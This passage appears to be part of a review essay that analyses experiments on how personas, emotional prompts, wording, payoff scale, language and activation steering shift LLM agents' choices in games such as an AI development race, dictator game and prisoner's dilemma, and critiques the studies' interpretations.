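V is the agent's estimate of its chance of avoiding an attack. The exponent θ works like ρ in the lottery experiments, so an agent with θ = 1 maximizes expected points and one with a lower θ is risk-averse. At θ = 0, all rewards count the same, so the agent considers only safety.

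| Persona, in summary | Average θ |
|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise, so take the safe option | 0.00 |
| Risk-taking is usually unwise, so lean toward safety | 0.00 |
| Highest average payoff is best, so weigh gains and losses evenly | 0.33 |
| A fair risk is worthwhile if the reward justifies it | 0.57 |
| Risk and safety matter about equally | 0.70 |
| Risk-taking is usually worthwhile, so lean toward boldness | 1.40 |
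| Moderate risks are usually worthwhile, so lean toward boldness | 1.43 |
| Risks for a larger reward are worthwhile, so go for the bold option | 1.46 |

People in the same game averaged 0.74. The personas therefore moved the agents well above and well below that average, although no persona contained any information about the game.

All 100 agents with the two most cautious personas stayed at location 1 in every round, even though one of those personas instructed them only to "lean toward the safer option". Tak and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their lotteries, where even mild fear stopped the model from gambling.

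Agents given another persona were instructed to seek the highest average payoff, which should give a θ of 1, but their θ averaged 0.33. When Okada and colleagues used this persona again with 200 agents, the agents earned 7.7 points per round in the later part of the game. Agents with no persona earned 11.6, and agents that leaned toward boldness earned 14.7, even though the predator caught them in 58% of rounds. The paper calls the payoff-maximizing persona "averse", which describes the agents' behavior rather than their instructions.

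A smaller pilot compared three ways of writing a persona, with five levels of each and ten agents per level. With statements about broad personality traits, the average θ ranged from 0.07 to 0.92. It ranged from 0.00 to 1.35 when the persona named the risk attitude directly, as in "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person". Adding what the agent intends to do when a choice involves risk gave almost the same range, 0.00 to 1.34.

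For this model, then, an attitude to risk had more effect than a personality trait, and adding an explicit intention made no further difference. The model could apparently infer the behavior from the name of the attitude alone. Some trait statements may have described risk-taking poorly, so a weak effect doesn't prove that the model ignores traits.

A persona can have less effect when an agent works with a partner. Okada and colleagues paired agents and placed each pair at the midpoint of the two agents' choices. The more cautious agent moved an average of 0.67 locations toward its partner, while the bolder one moved 0.36. In human pairs, the bolder person moved further. A cautious persona may therefore look safer when tested on a single agent than it would in a team with a bold partner.

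### The AI development race

The race that Pham and colleagues published in August 2026 tests risk personas on newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Two agents run rival AI companies and choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round, without seeing the other's choice first. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also pays more in the round itself:

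| This company | Rival | Payoff for the round |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1.0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and every later round, which makes nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and a tie splits the prize. But the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out both the prize and everything it earned along the way. The chance of a setback is

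q = p × (number of Unsafe rounds / total number of rounds),

where p is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the race. A company that finishes behind gets no prize but can't suffer a setback, so it keeps its payoffs from the rounds.

The table shows a company's expected total after nine rounds if both companies stick to one move throughout.

| This company | Rival | p = 10% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
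| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At the lowest risk, playing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At the higher risks, always playing Unsafe is a bad choice against a rival that always plays Safe. But even when p is 90%, a single Unsafe round against that rival breaks the tie and wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback. The expected total is 99.4 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. An occasional Unsafe move is therefore not necessarily reckless, and the best strategy depends on both the rival and the risk.

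The models played very differently even without a persona. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56%, but they varied much more than the copies of any one model. Pham and colleagues grouped the games by their sequence of moves and found 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two, and in both of those the two companies started with Safe moves.

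The researchers then described each company's executive as having one of six levels of risk tolerance. They adapted the levels from the Eckel–Grossman scale, on which people choose among six gambles of increasing risk. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model chose Unsafe at the highest level than at the lowest.

| Model | Increase in Unsafe play |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.5 |
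| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.3 |

These effects are large, and each model had at least 330 players per level. Unsafe play rose at every step, except in the two nano models, where it fell by less than one point at the second level. But the same label had different effects on different models. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest Unsafe rate of the seven models at the first level and nearly the highest at the last, while GPT-5-nano went from fifth-highest to lowest. A developer can't assume that a "moderately bold" persona will be equally bold in another model.

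For some models, the persona mattered far more than the danger. With no persona, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 57.7% of the time when p was 10% and 56.7% when p was 90%. Changing the persona shifted its rate of Unsafe choices by 98 percentage points, so at the boldest level it must have played Unsafe almost always, even when p was 90%. Two such agents could expect about 7 points each in a nine-round race, compared with 59 if both played Safe.

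With no persona, Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so the actual risk changed its behavior even more than the persona did. Gemini 3 Flash was in between, and its rate of Unsafe play fell from 100% to 53.9% as the risk increased. These baselines come from only ten races per model and risk level, but the small sample can't explain such large differences among the models.

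### A persona as a policy prompt

In the human version of the race, by contrast, the risk preferences that 341 people showed in real-money choices among the six gambles barely predicted how often they played Unsafe (r = −0.015). The average rate of Unsafe play was between 49% and 62% in all six groups. Risk preferences did differ, though, among people with different patterns of moves.

Pham and colleagues conclude that a risk persona is a "strong policy prompt" rather than evidence of a stable risk preference, meaning that the model plays the way the label describes. The foraging pilot fits this reading, because naming an attitude alone worked as well as naming it and adding an intention to act on it. On this reading, the 98-point effect shows how well a model can follow a description, not how much risk it would take by default.

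This interpretation is convincing, but the comparison with people supports it less than it seems to. The human result is based on preferences people already had, while the models were assigned theirs. People might change their play dramatically too if an experimenter asked them to act as a reckless executive. A closer comparison would give people and models the same role, or have models without a persona choose among the gambles and then play the race. The second test would work only if the models' choices differed, and copies of the same model may all choose the same gamble.

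The persona results come from a separate experiment, not a direct comparison with the human one. For three models, the researchers checked whether the game's own setback risk could explain the result, and the persona effect remained large. They tested rule comprehension in detail only on the small Qwen model, so it isn't clear how well the newer models calculated their payoffs.

Further races with three to five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, show how a persona can hide other influences on behavior. The table combines all positions in the race.

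| Persona | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 84% |
| Two most cautious levels | 7% | 3% |
| Two middle levels | 38% | 95% |
| Two boldest levels | 58% | 99% |

GPT-5.4-nano almost always played Safe under the cautious personas and Unsafe under all the others, including the middle ones, whether it was leading or behind. An evaluator who tested only the middle and boldest personas would have concluded that the persona barely affects its choices.

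GPT-5-nano responded more gradually, and its position in the race seemed to affect its choices. With no persona, it played Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, similar to how people take more risks when they fall behind. Under the boldest personas, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

Playing Unsafe moves a company forward faster, so agents that already play Unsafe often are more likely to be in the lead. This selection could produce the reversal even if an agent's position had no effect on its next move, and Pham and colleagues don't conclude that bold agents become more reckless when they lead. An experimenter could separate the effect of position from selection by placing agents with the same history in different positions and comparing their next choices.

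### Rich and poor gamblers

In the race, the persona describes an attitude that the model turns into behavior. In a gambling experiment with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, the persona also included the goal. The experiment, reported in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), tested whether rich and poor characters would gamble as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory predicts. According to that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they tend to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses.

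Each agent played a slot machine for up to 50 rounds, choosing each round whether to bet or stop. A winning bet returned twice the stake. One machine paid out 50% of the time, another 35%, and the third started at 40% and became more likely to pay out after each loss. The agents didn't know the odds. Each persona played 50 sessions on each machine.

| Persona | Starting balance | Stated goal | Average rounds |
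|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.11 |
| Middle | $500 | Achieve steady growth while managing risk | 7.83 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve finances | 37.39 |

Every session includes at least one decision, so an average of 1.11 rounds means that the rich agent usually stopped without betting. It placed only 16 bets in 150 sessions. Dubedy's counts of decisions and bets imply that the poor agent chose to stop in only about five of its 150 sessions, so the others ended at the 50-round limit or, presumably, when it ran out of money.

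The poor agent's persistence was costly on the 35% machine, which returned an average of 70 cents per dollar bet. The agent bet an average of $6.74 per round across all the machines. Betting that much on the 35% machine, it could expect to lose about $2 per round and use up its $50 in about 25 rounds. Its own risk ratings hardly changed during the sessions, so there is little sign that it learned from its losses.

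The personas contain instructions about risk, although Dubedy describes the pattern as prospect theory emerging without instructions. The rich agent's goal is to avoid unnecessary risk, and somebody who wants to preserve $10,000 doesn't need to gamble at all. The poor agent's goal is to take risks. Both agents largely did what their prompts asked, although the poor agent's bets don't look very "calculated". Prospect theory alone also doesn't predict that an agent starting with $50 will seek risk, because having little money is different from facing a loss.

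Dubedy responds to the concern about instructions by arguing that the prompts didn't specify how long to play or how often to describe the strategy as risk-seeking. That is true, but an instruction can produce a behavior without specifying every detail. Dubedy also acknowledges that the model may be completing stereotypes about rich and poor people, and that the rich agent has 200 times as much money as the poor one. This difference matters because a $5 bet is 10% of the poor agent's money but only 0.05% of the rich agent's.

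The experiment therefore shows that role, balance and goal together have a very large effect, but it does not isolate the effect of wealth. Swapping the goals would be a simple way to test what wealth contributes. If an agent with $50 and the goal of preserving its wealth stopped at once, while one with $10,000 and the goal of taking calculated risks kept playing, the goal would explain most of the result. A version with no stated goal would then show how much the words "rich" and "poor" affect behavior by themselves.

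## The wording, stakes and language of the task

Emotional prompts and personas describe the agent, but experimenters can also change only how they present the task. If the agent then chooses differently, one can judge whether that is a fault by asking whether someone who had read both versions carefully could give a good reason for the change. For example, "The other player is 90% similar to you" and "The other player is 10% different from you" state the same fact, so an agent that understands both should act the same way. "The other player has signed a contract with you" adds a fact that many people would want an agent to take into account.

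*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested whether agents in a prisoner's dilemma behaved differently when told how different their co-player was from them, as a percentage, instead of the equivalent similarity. With the difference wording, the Gemini and GPT models hardly changed, DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, and Gemma stopped cooperating unless the difference was 0%. Both wordings state the same fact, so the facts can't justify Gemma's change. With most other rewordings, it is harder to judge whether a change in behavior is justified.

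### Sharing a pot or selling some yen

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested ten open models from 2024 and 2025 on a variant of the dictator game. The agent offers another player a share of a pot and keeps the rest if the player accepts, or the whole pot if the player refuses. An agent that wants only money should therefore offer nothing.

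The researchers then disguised the game as a currency exchange. A user has returned from Japan with yen worth, say, $1,000, and an acquaintance wants to buy them. The user asks what discount to offer. At 10%, the user gets $900 and the acquaintance gains $100, the same split as if the user had offered 10% of a $1,000 pot. If the acquaintance declines, the user exchanges the yen elsewhere for the full $1,000.

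The table shows the average offer or discount, as estimated by the paper's regressions for prompts that didn't ask for a reason.

| Model | Pot, agent plays | Pot, agent advises | Yen, agent advises | Yen, first-person variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 51% | 53% | 39% | 15% |
| Phi 4 | 54% | 52% | 53% | 37% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 30% | 16% | 31% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34% | 35% | 13% | 24% |
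| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick offered about 46% and 20% of the pot when they played the game, but nothing in the currency versions. Disguising the game therefore usually made models keep more, though by very different amounts. Phi 4's offer didn't change in one currency version and fell by 17 percentage points in the other. Asking OLMo 2 to explain its answer lowered its yen discount from 39% to 17%, a larger drop than the one between its pot offer and its yen discount.

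Cook and colleagues suggest that the disguises work partly by increasing social distance, since people give less to strangers. But changing the acquaintance to a best friend changed no model's discount by more than about two points. They also suggest that the disguise keeps models from recalling the academic literature on these games, and the models' stated reasons support this. Phi 4 justified offering 40% by saying that such offers "are commonly accepted". Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, but in this game Phi 4 keeps the whole pot if the offer is refused. Some of the apparent generosity may therefore come from recalling the ultimatum game.

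The disguise also fails the requirement that it add no information, because it changes who owns the money. In the original prompt, a pot "must be divided between us", which suggests that it belongs to neither player, whereas in the disguised version the yen already belong to the user. Somebody could reasonably share a windfall equally and still refuse to sell their own money at half price.

A similar problem affects the comparison between playing and advising. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 44% when told that it was Player A, but under 1% when advising Player A. The researchers attribute such differences to the model's role. However, only the adviser's prompt includes a goal, which is for Player A to get as many points as possible, so Mistral may simply have followed that goal. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 are more worrying, because they advised giving away about half of the pot despite the goal.

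### What the offers imply about preferences

Cook and colleagues used the offers to estimate how much each model dislikes inequality. Their formula, adapted from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, gives the value of offering a share p of the pot:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term is the share the agent keeps. The α term penalizes keeping more than half, and the β term penalizes keeping less. An even split has neither penalty, so its value is always 0.5. Keeping everything has a value of 1 − α. The agent therefore does best by keeping everything if α is below 0.5 and by splitting evenly if α is above 0.5.

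The paper cites a human average of about 0.42 for α, which makes keeping everything worth 0.58. The estimate for Phi 4 is about 1.5, which makes keeping everything worth −0.5, and OLMo 2's is about 3.7. Only Maverick's estimate, 0.17, is below the human average. Gemma 3 always offered zero, so its α could not be estimated.

These numbers summarize the agents' answers when the choice was presented in one way. Scout's α of about 2.6 predicts an even split, yet Scout offered about 1% as an adviser and nothing in the currency versions. Cook and colleagues describe the preferences as structured but malleable. The evidence seems to support "malleable" better than "structured", because an α that holds for only one story can't predict what an agent will do in another.

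The same paper tested 60 personas with details such as age, occupation and home town. The personas explained less than 6% of the variation in offers for six models, but 65% for Gemma 3, which the currency story hadn't affected. Gemma's average offer also differed by 18.5 percentage points depending on whether the persona was in the system prompt or the user's message, even though the placement gives no reason to choose differently.

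### Multiplying every payoff

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, changed only the numbers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, multiplying every penalty by a constant λ, from 0.01 to 1,000. Their prompt describes a criminal interrogation and instructs the agent to minimize its total penalty over ten rounds. The table shows the agent's penalties before scaling and with λ = 0.1.

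| Agent | Other player | Original penalty | Penalty × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 0.2 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 10 | 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 6 | 0.6 |

Scaling keeps the four penalties in the same order, so both versions are prisoner's dilemmas and defecting is the better reply to either move. Uncertainty about the other player makes no difference either. If the other player cooperates with probability q, the expected penalty in a single round is λ(10 − 8q) for cooperating and λ(6 − 6q) for defecting. Cooperation costs an extra

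λ(4 − 2q),

which is positive for every q and every λ. Scaling changes the size of that cost but never the better move, and the totals over ten rounds scale in the same way.

An agent that weighs more than penalties could still have a reason to respond to the stakes. Suppose it counts betraying its partner as equal to 3 penalty points. At the original scale, cooperating adds between 2 and 4 points to its penalty, so its choice depends on what it expects the other player to do. At λ = 0.1, cooperating adds at most 0.4 points and the agent always cooperates, while at λ = 10 it adds at least 20 and the agent always defects. An agent with a fixed moral concern should therefore cooperate less as the stakes grow.

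Two of the five models clearly did the opposite. Each figure below averages 200 games between copies of the same model, across five languages.

| Model | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 | λ = 1,000 | Range over ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 45% | 40% | 8 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 42% | 41% | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 77% | 68% | 19 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 58% | 65% | 24 points |
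| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 81% | 87% | 64 points |

All five ranges are too large to be due to chance, but Grok's cooperation didn't rise steadily. It was 82% at λ = 0.25, 63% at 0.5 and 81% at 1, then fell from 88% at 10 to 65% at 100 before recovering. A consistent response to the stakes wouldn't produce those dips, so Grok was probably reacting to something about the particular numbers. The number of decimal places doesn't seem to be the cause in general, since changing it moved Gemini's cooperation by only about one point, but the researchers didn't report that check for Grok.

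*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, by contrast, found that cooperation in its representative models was robust to the exact payoffs. It added 3 or 7 units to a player's payoff whenever the other player cooperated, which also leaves the advantage of defecting unchanged. The two results may be compatible, because much of the change that Han and colleagues found occurred at or below λ = 1, where the prompts contain fractions or small numbers.

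### Scaling and personas together

In the scaling experiment, every agent was told either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", with no neutral prompt, so the effects of persona and stakes can be compared directly. Qwen cooperated in 7% of rounds with the cooperative persona and 80% with the selfish one, a far larger difference than its 10-point range across scales. For Grok, the range across scales was larger than the effect of persona at any single scale.

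Han and colleagues suggest that Qwen's reversal may come from the interrogation setting, where a "cooperative" suspect may be one who cooperates with the police. If so, the setting changed the meaning of the persona, and the same persona in a business story might produce the opposite result.

The averages also hide two opposite changes in Claude's cooperation. Between λ = 0.1 and 0.25, its overall cooperation rate barely moved, from 38% to 37%, but the published differences between personas imply that the rate rose from about 26% to 47% for the cooperative persona and fell from about 50% to 27% for the selfish one. Gemini's persona effect also reversed between those scales, and nobody has yet explained why.

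### The language of the prompt

Han and colleagues ran every condition in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The Chinese and Arabic prompts list penalties but tell the agent to maximize its reward, a mistake inherited from an earlier study. An agent that took this literally would seek the larger numbers and always choose the cooperative option. Differences involving those two languages may therefore not be due to language.

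Results still differed among the other three languages. At the original scale, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 86% of rounds in English, 55% in French and 50% in Vietnamese. Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated least in Vietnamese (26%, compared with 44% in English), but Grok cooperated most in Vietnamese (99%). Each figure comes from 40 games.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* found that cooperation in a public goods game often fell faster in Vietnamese than in English. It used older models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, with six to ten runs per model. Grok's result suggests that Vietnamese doesn't generally have this effect.

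Language also changed how much the stakes mattered. Grok's cooperation rose from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at the largest in English, and from 39% to 66% in Chinese. Translating a task should not add any facts, so these differences are hard to justify unless the translated instructions differ in some way the researchers missed.

### Names, relationships and moral contexts

In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) had four GPT-4o-mini agents play a public goods game. They told two of the agents it was the "Teamwork Game" and the other two it was the "Taxation Game". Each dollar an agent contributed returned 40 cents to that agent under either name.

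In the first of five rounds, the "Teamwork" agents contributed 75% of their money and the "Taxation" agents 30%. In an earlier experiment with people, the averages were 60% and 40%. By the fifth round, the agents' contributions had moved to 55% and 45%. The researchers interpret this as the fading of a psychological effect. A simpler explanation is that the agents may have used the name to guess how generous the other players would be, and after four rounds they had seen actual results.

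Sreedhar and colleagues also had agents read three sentences before a one-round game. Agents contributed about 65% after reading sentences such as "we are family" and about 30% after reading sentences such as "I want to profit". The second group's sentences nearly state a goal, so the manipulation resembles a persona more than a neutral rewording.

The relationship between the players is more clearly relevant. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends raises cooperation by 31 percentage points compared with a business setting. The estimate covers three models and four games, but it uses rates reconstructed from earlier publications, not new runs. The payoffs are identical, but people commonly treat friends differently from business rivals, so an agent that does the same isn't necessarily confused.

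*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) gave agents explicit moral reasons to cooperate. It placed the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in three business stories. In one, partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, competing companies could violate users' privacy, and in the third they could use an environmentally harmful process. The prompts set no goal, and each agent faced an opponent that always cooperated or always defected. The table shows how often agents cooperated, or how much they contributed, averaged over both games.

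| Model | Neutral version | Moral contexts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral contexts and took less for themselves as a result. GPT-4o's payoff fell from 79.8% to 32.3%, where 0% is the lowest payoff available in each round and 100% is the highest. Most models behaved best when a contract was at stake and worst when users' privacy was at stake.

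Backmann and colleagues also checked whether wording alone could have caused such changes. They wrote three paraphrases of each of two prompts and tested them on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrasing changed the moral score by an average of 1.8 percentage points, whereas the moral contexts raised GPT-4o's score by 48 points. Two prompts are a small sample, and DeepSeek-R1 already cooperated so rarely that it could not cooperate much less. Even so, the difference suggests that GPT-4o was responding to the content of the stories rather than to their wording.

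GPT-4o's large shift is easier to defend than Qwen's small one if shifts are judged by whether there was a good reason for them. Qwen was the most consistent model in the table only because a signed contract or harm to the public barely changed its behavior. A benchmark that rewarded identical behavior across prompts would rank Qwen first among the nine models.

Later models also differ widely in how they act when the moral stakes are explicit. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on realistic high-stakes scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the action best for both sides combined 98% of the time, GPT-5.2 59%, Gemini 3 Pro 9% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. One scenario made the agent a defense minister deciding whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. The prompt described both the risk of accidental escalation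 and the military advantage of accelerating while the rival held back. Claude chose the limits and Grok chose to accelerate.

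## Changing emotion inside the model

In every experiment described so far, the agent received the emotion or persona as text, so the model could treat it as an instruction to follow or a fact to weigh. In activation steering, the agent reads a neutral prompt while the experimenters alter the numbers that the model computes from it. If the agent then plays as a frightened or angry person might, it can't be following an instruction to act that way, because the prompt contains none.

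### Steering in four steps

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Steering relies on the assumption that a concept such as fear corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. The basic procedure is:

1. Collect texts that express fear and texts that don't.
2. Run the model on both sets and record its activations at a chosen layer.
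3. Average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector, s.
4. Give the model its task and add s to its activations as it runs, multiplied by a strength α.

If h is the original activation, the model continues with

h′ = h + α·s.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and a model's activations averaged (5, 6) over frightening texts and (2, 2) over other texts. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives a vector of length 1, s = (0.6, 0.8). Now the model reads a neutral lottery prompt, and its activation is (2, 1). Its position along the fear direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. With α = 6, steering changes the activation to

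(2, 1) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.6, 5.8).

The new position along the fear direction is 8.0, close to the frightening texts' average of 7.8. If later layers select the gamble whenever the activation's first number is larger than its second, the model would have gambled before the change but would now take the sure amount. At α = 1, the activation would be (2.6, 1.8), and the model would still gamble.

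The vector captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of texts. That may include their topic or style as well as fear.

### Small models in seven games

In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (April 2026), Lin, Du and colleagues steered 23 open models of up to about 4 billion parameters. They started with short accounts of events that had made people feel anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness or surprise, and kept those where at least 80% of validators agreed on the emotion. They then steered the middle third of each model's layers simultaneously, at strengths from 0.6 to 1.5.

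The models played seven games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. In the trust game, one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. In the stag hunt, players do best by cooperating, but only if the others cooperate too. The other three were a bidding war in which players are tempted to keep bidding to avoid a loss, a sealed-bid auction and a number-guessing game. The researchers set the games in scenarios from the strategy games Diplomacy and StarCraft II and from invented workplaces.

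They measured the results in two ways. Drift magnitude is how far steering moves a choice, as a share of the possible range:

drift = average of |y(steered) − y(neutral)| / R,

where y is the choice and R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible choices. Aligned drift counts movement as positive only if it goes the way human studies suggest:

aligned drift = average of d × (y(steered) − y(neutral)) / R.

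Here d is +1 if the emotion should raise the choice, −1 if it should lower it and 0 if no clear effect is expected.

Suppose a model sends $50 out of $100 in each of two trust games. With fear steering, it sends $20 in one and $80 in the other. Both choices moved by 30% of the range, so drift is 0.3. Fear should reduce trust, so the first change counts as +0.3 and the second as −0.3, and aligned drift is zero.

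The second measure has a low maximum because d = 0 for 19 of the 42 combinations of game and emotion. Any movement in those combinations adds to drift but can't add to aligned drift. Lin and colleagues based d on psychological theory where human evidence was sparse.

### Random vectors move choices just as far

Steering could change a choice simply by disturbing the model. In the two-number example, the vector (−0.8, 0.6) is at right angles to the fear direction. Adding it with α = 6 gives (−2.8, 4.6). The position along the fear direction is still 2.0, but the second number is now larger than the first, so the model takes the sure amount. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that fear had made the model cautious.

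Lin and colleagues ran this control with random vectors. According to the caption of their main table, one column holds the random results. It must be the last column, because the one before it is the average of the nine game columns. For Llama-3.2-1B, drift was 0.393 with emotion vectors and 0.401 with random ones. The table below averages the paper's figures over all 23 models. "With reasoning" means that the researchers prompted the model to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting).

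| Vector | Drift, no reasoning | Drift, with reasoning | Aligned drift, no reasoning | Aligned drift, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.225 | 0.256 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.228 | 0.263 | −0.002 | 0.003 |

With reasoning, random vectors caused slightly more drift than emotion vectors in every model. The paper concludes that emotion steering makes decisions vulnerable across model families, but this control suggests that adding almost any vector of that size would have a similar effect. A separate test with random sampling found significant changes in 256 of 378 conditions, but it compared emotion steering only with no steering, so these changes may not be specific to emotion either.

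Aligned drift is better evidence for an effect of emotion, because random vectors produce almost none. The effect is small, about 3% of the possible range, and nearly half of it comes from the responder role in the ultimatum game. People in that role are expected to reject more offers under anger, disgust, fear and sadness, so a model that rejected more offers whatever the emotion would count as human-like for all four. Without that role, average aligned drift with reasoning falls to about 0.018. These models seem to have a slight human-like tendency, along with a much larger disturbance that has little to do with emotion.

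Two patterns in the data should be checked before anyone relies on the exact figures. With reasoning, the gap between random and emotion drift is between 0.005 and 0.008 in all 23 models, although drift ranges from 0.126 to 0.393. Random vectors should make that gap vary more. Gemma-3 4B also drifted by about 0.23 at every steering strength, even when the strength more than doubled. A run without steering (α = 0) should show no drift, so any drift would mean that something else was changing the answers.

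### Whether the models registered fear

As a manipulation check, Lin and colleagues also asked the Qwen2.5 models to report their current emotional state by choosing one of the six emotions or "neutral". This time they steered one layer at a time, and a layer passed if the target emotion became the most probable answer. The table shows how many of the 88 layers across the three models passed.

| Emotion | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 20 | α = 80 |
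|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 20 | 15 | 23 | 29 |
| Happiness | 3 | 24 | 29 | 19 |
| Sadness | 0 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| Fear | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Disgust | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Surprise | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

In the games, α never exceeded 1.5. At α = 1, no layer passed for fear, disgust, surprise or sadness. The comparison isn't direct, because the games steered 8 to 12 layers of these models at once. But if the effects of steering add up across layers, a strength of 1.5 in 12 layers equals 18 in a single layer, and even at 20 only two layers passed for fear. A direct test would ask for the emotional report under the same steering as in the games, but the paper doesn't include one.

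The anger results look better but are hard to interpret. More layers passed at α = 1 than at α = 10, which is odd if steering caused the answers. The models may have favored the anger label anyway, and the paper gives no count without steering.

The way the researchers built their vectors might explain some of the failures. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, rather than taking the difference between averages. Among frightening texts, that direction could reflect differences in topic. The method also can't distinguish a direction from its opposite, and the paper describes no step for choosing between them, so some vectors might have pointed away from the intended emotion.

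A failed self-report doesn't prove that the steering carried no emotion, since a model trained to deny feelings might answer "neutral" regardless. Still, the fear results in these games don't establish how a frightened model behaves. Ho and colleagues were more cautious in the deck experiment. They had six models rate the pleasantness and intensity of the scenes they imagined, then excluded the two whose ratings for anger and sadness clearly overlapped.

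### Graded changes and extreme ones

Tak and colleagues used much stronger steering on fewer layers. They scaled each vector to length 1 and added it to two layers of Qwen3-4B with a strength of 20 to 40. They chose this range to balance the emotional effect against the quality of the text. Qwen3-8B needed 80 to 100 and Olmo 3 only 8 to 10, so the same strength has different effects in different models.

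Qwen3-4B stopped gambling in the lotteries when a prompt told it to act even mildly afraid, but it changed gradually under steering. As the steering strength increased, its fitted ρ, the exponent that converts money into subjective value, fell from about 0.95 to 0.8. In the earlier choice between $50 for certain and a 55% chance of $100, under the same simplifying assumptions, an agent would gamble about 93% of the time at ρ = 0.95 and 28% at ρ = 0.8. The agent with ρ = 0.8 would still respond to a better offer, gambling about 92% of the time if the prize rose to $120.

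The coin flips gave a similar result. Steering gradually raised the weight the model gave to losses relative to gains from about 1 to 1.5. At 1.5, an agent risks $8 only if it can win more than $12. The fear prompt, by contrast, made the model refuse every flip.

Steering was also less reliable than prompting. Its effects varied between tasks and models, and strong steering made choices less sensitive to payoffs. In Olmo 3, prompting separated the fearful and neutral value curves more clearly than steering did. Tak and colleagues report no random-vector control, but a random vector would be unlikely to reproduce their main lottery pattern, in which fear reduced gambling and anger increased it.

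Prompting and steering also produced different written reasoning, which the researchers call "thinking about emotion" and "emotional thinking" respectively. In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose between $20 and $30. With an anger prompt, it wrote that an angry person might not care about money and answered "Indifferent". With anger steering, it wrote in an irritable tone and raised the possibility that the question was a trick, but it chose the $30.

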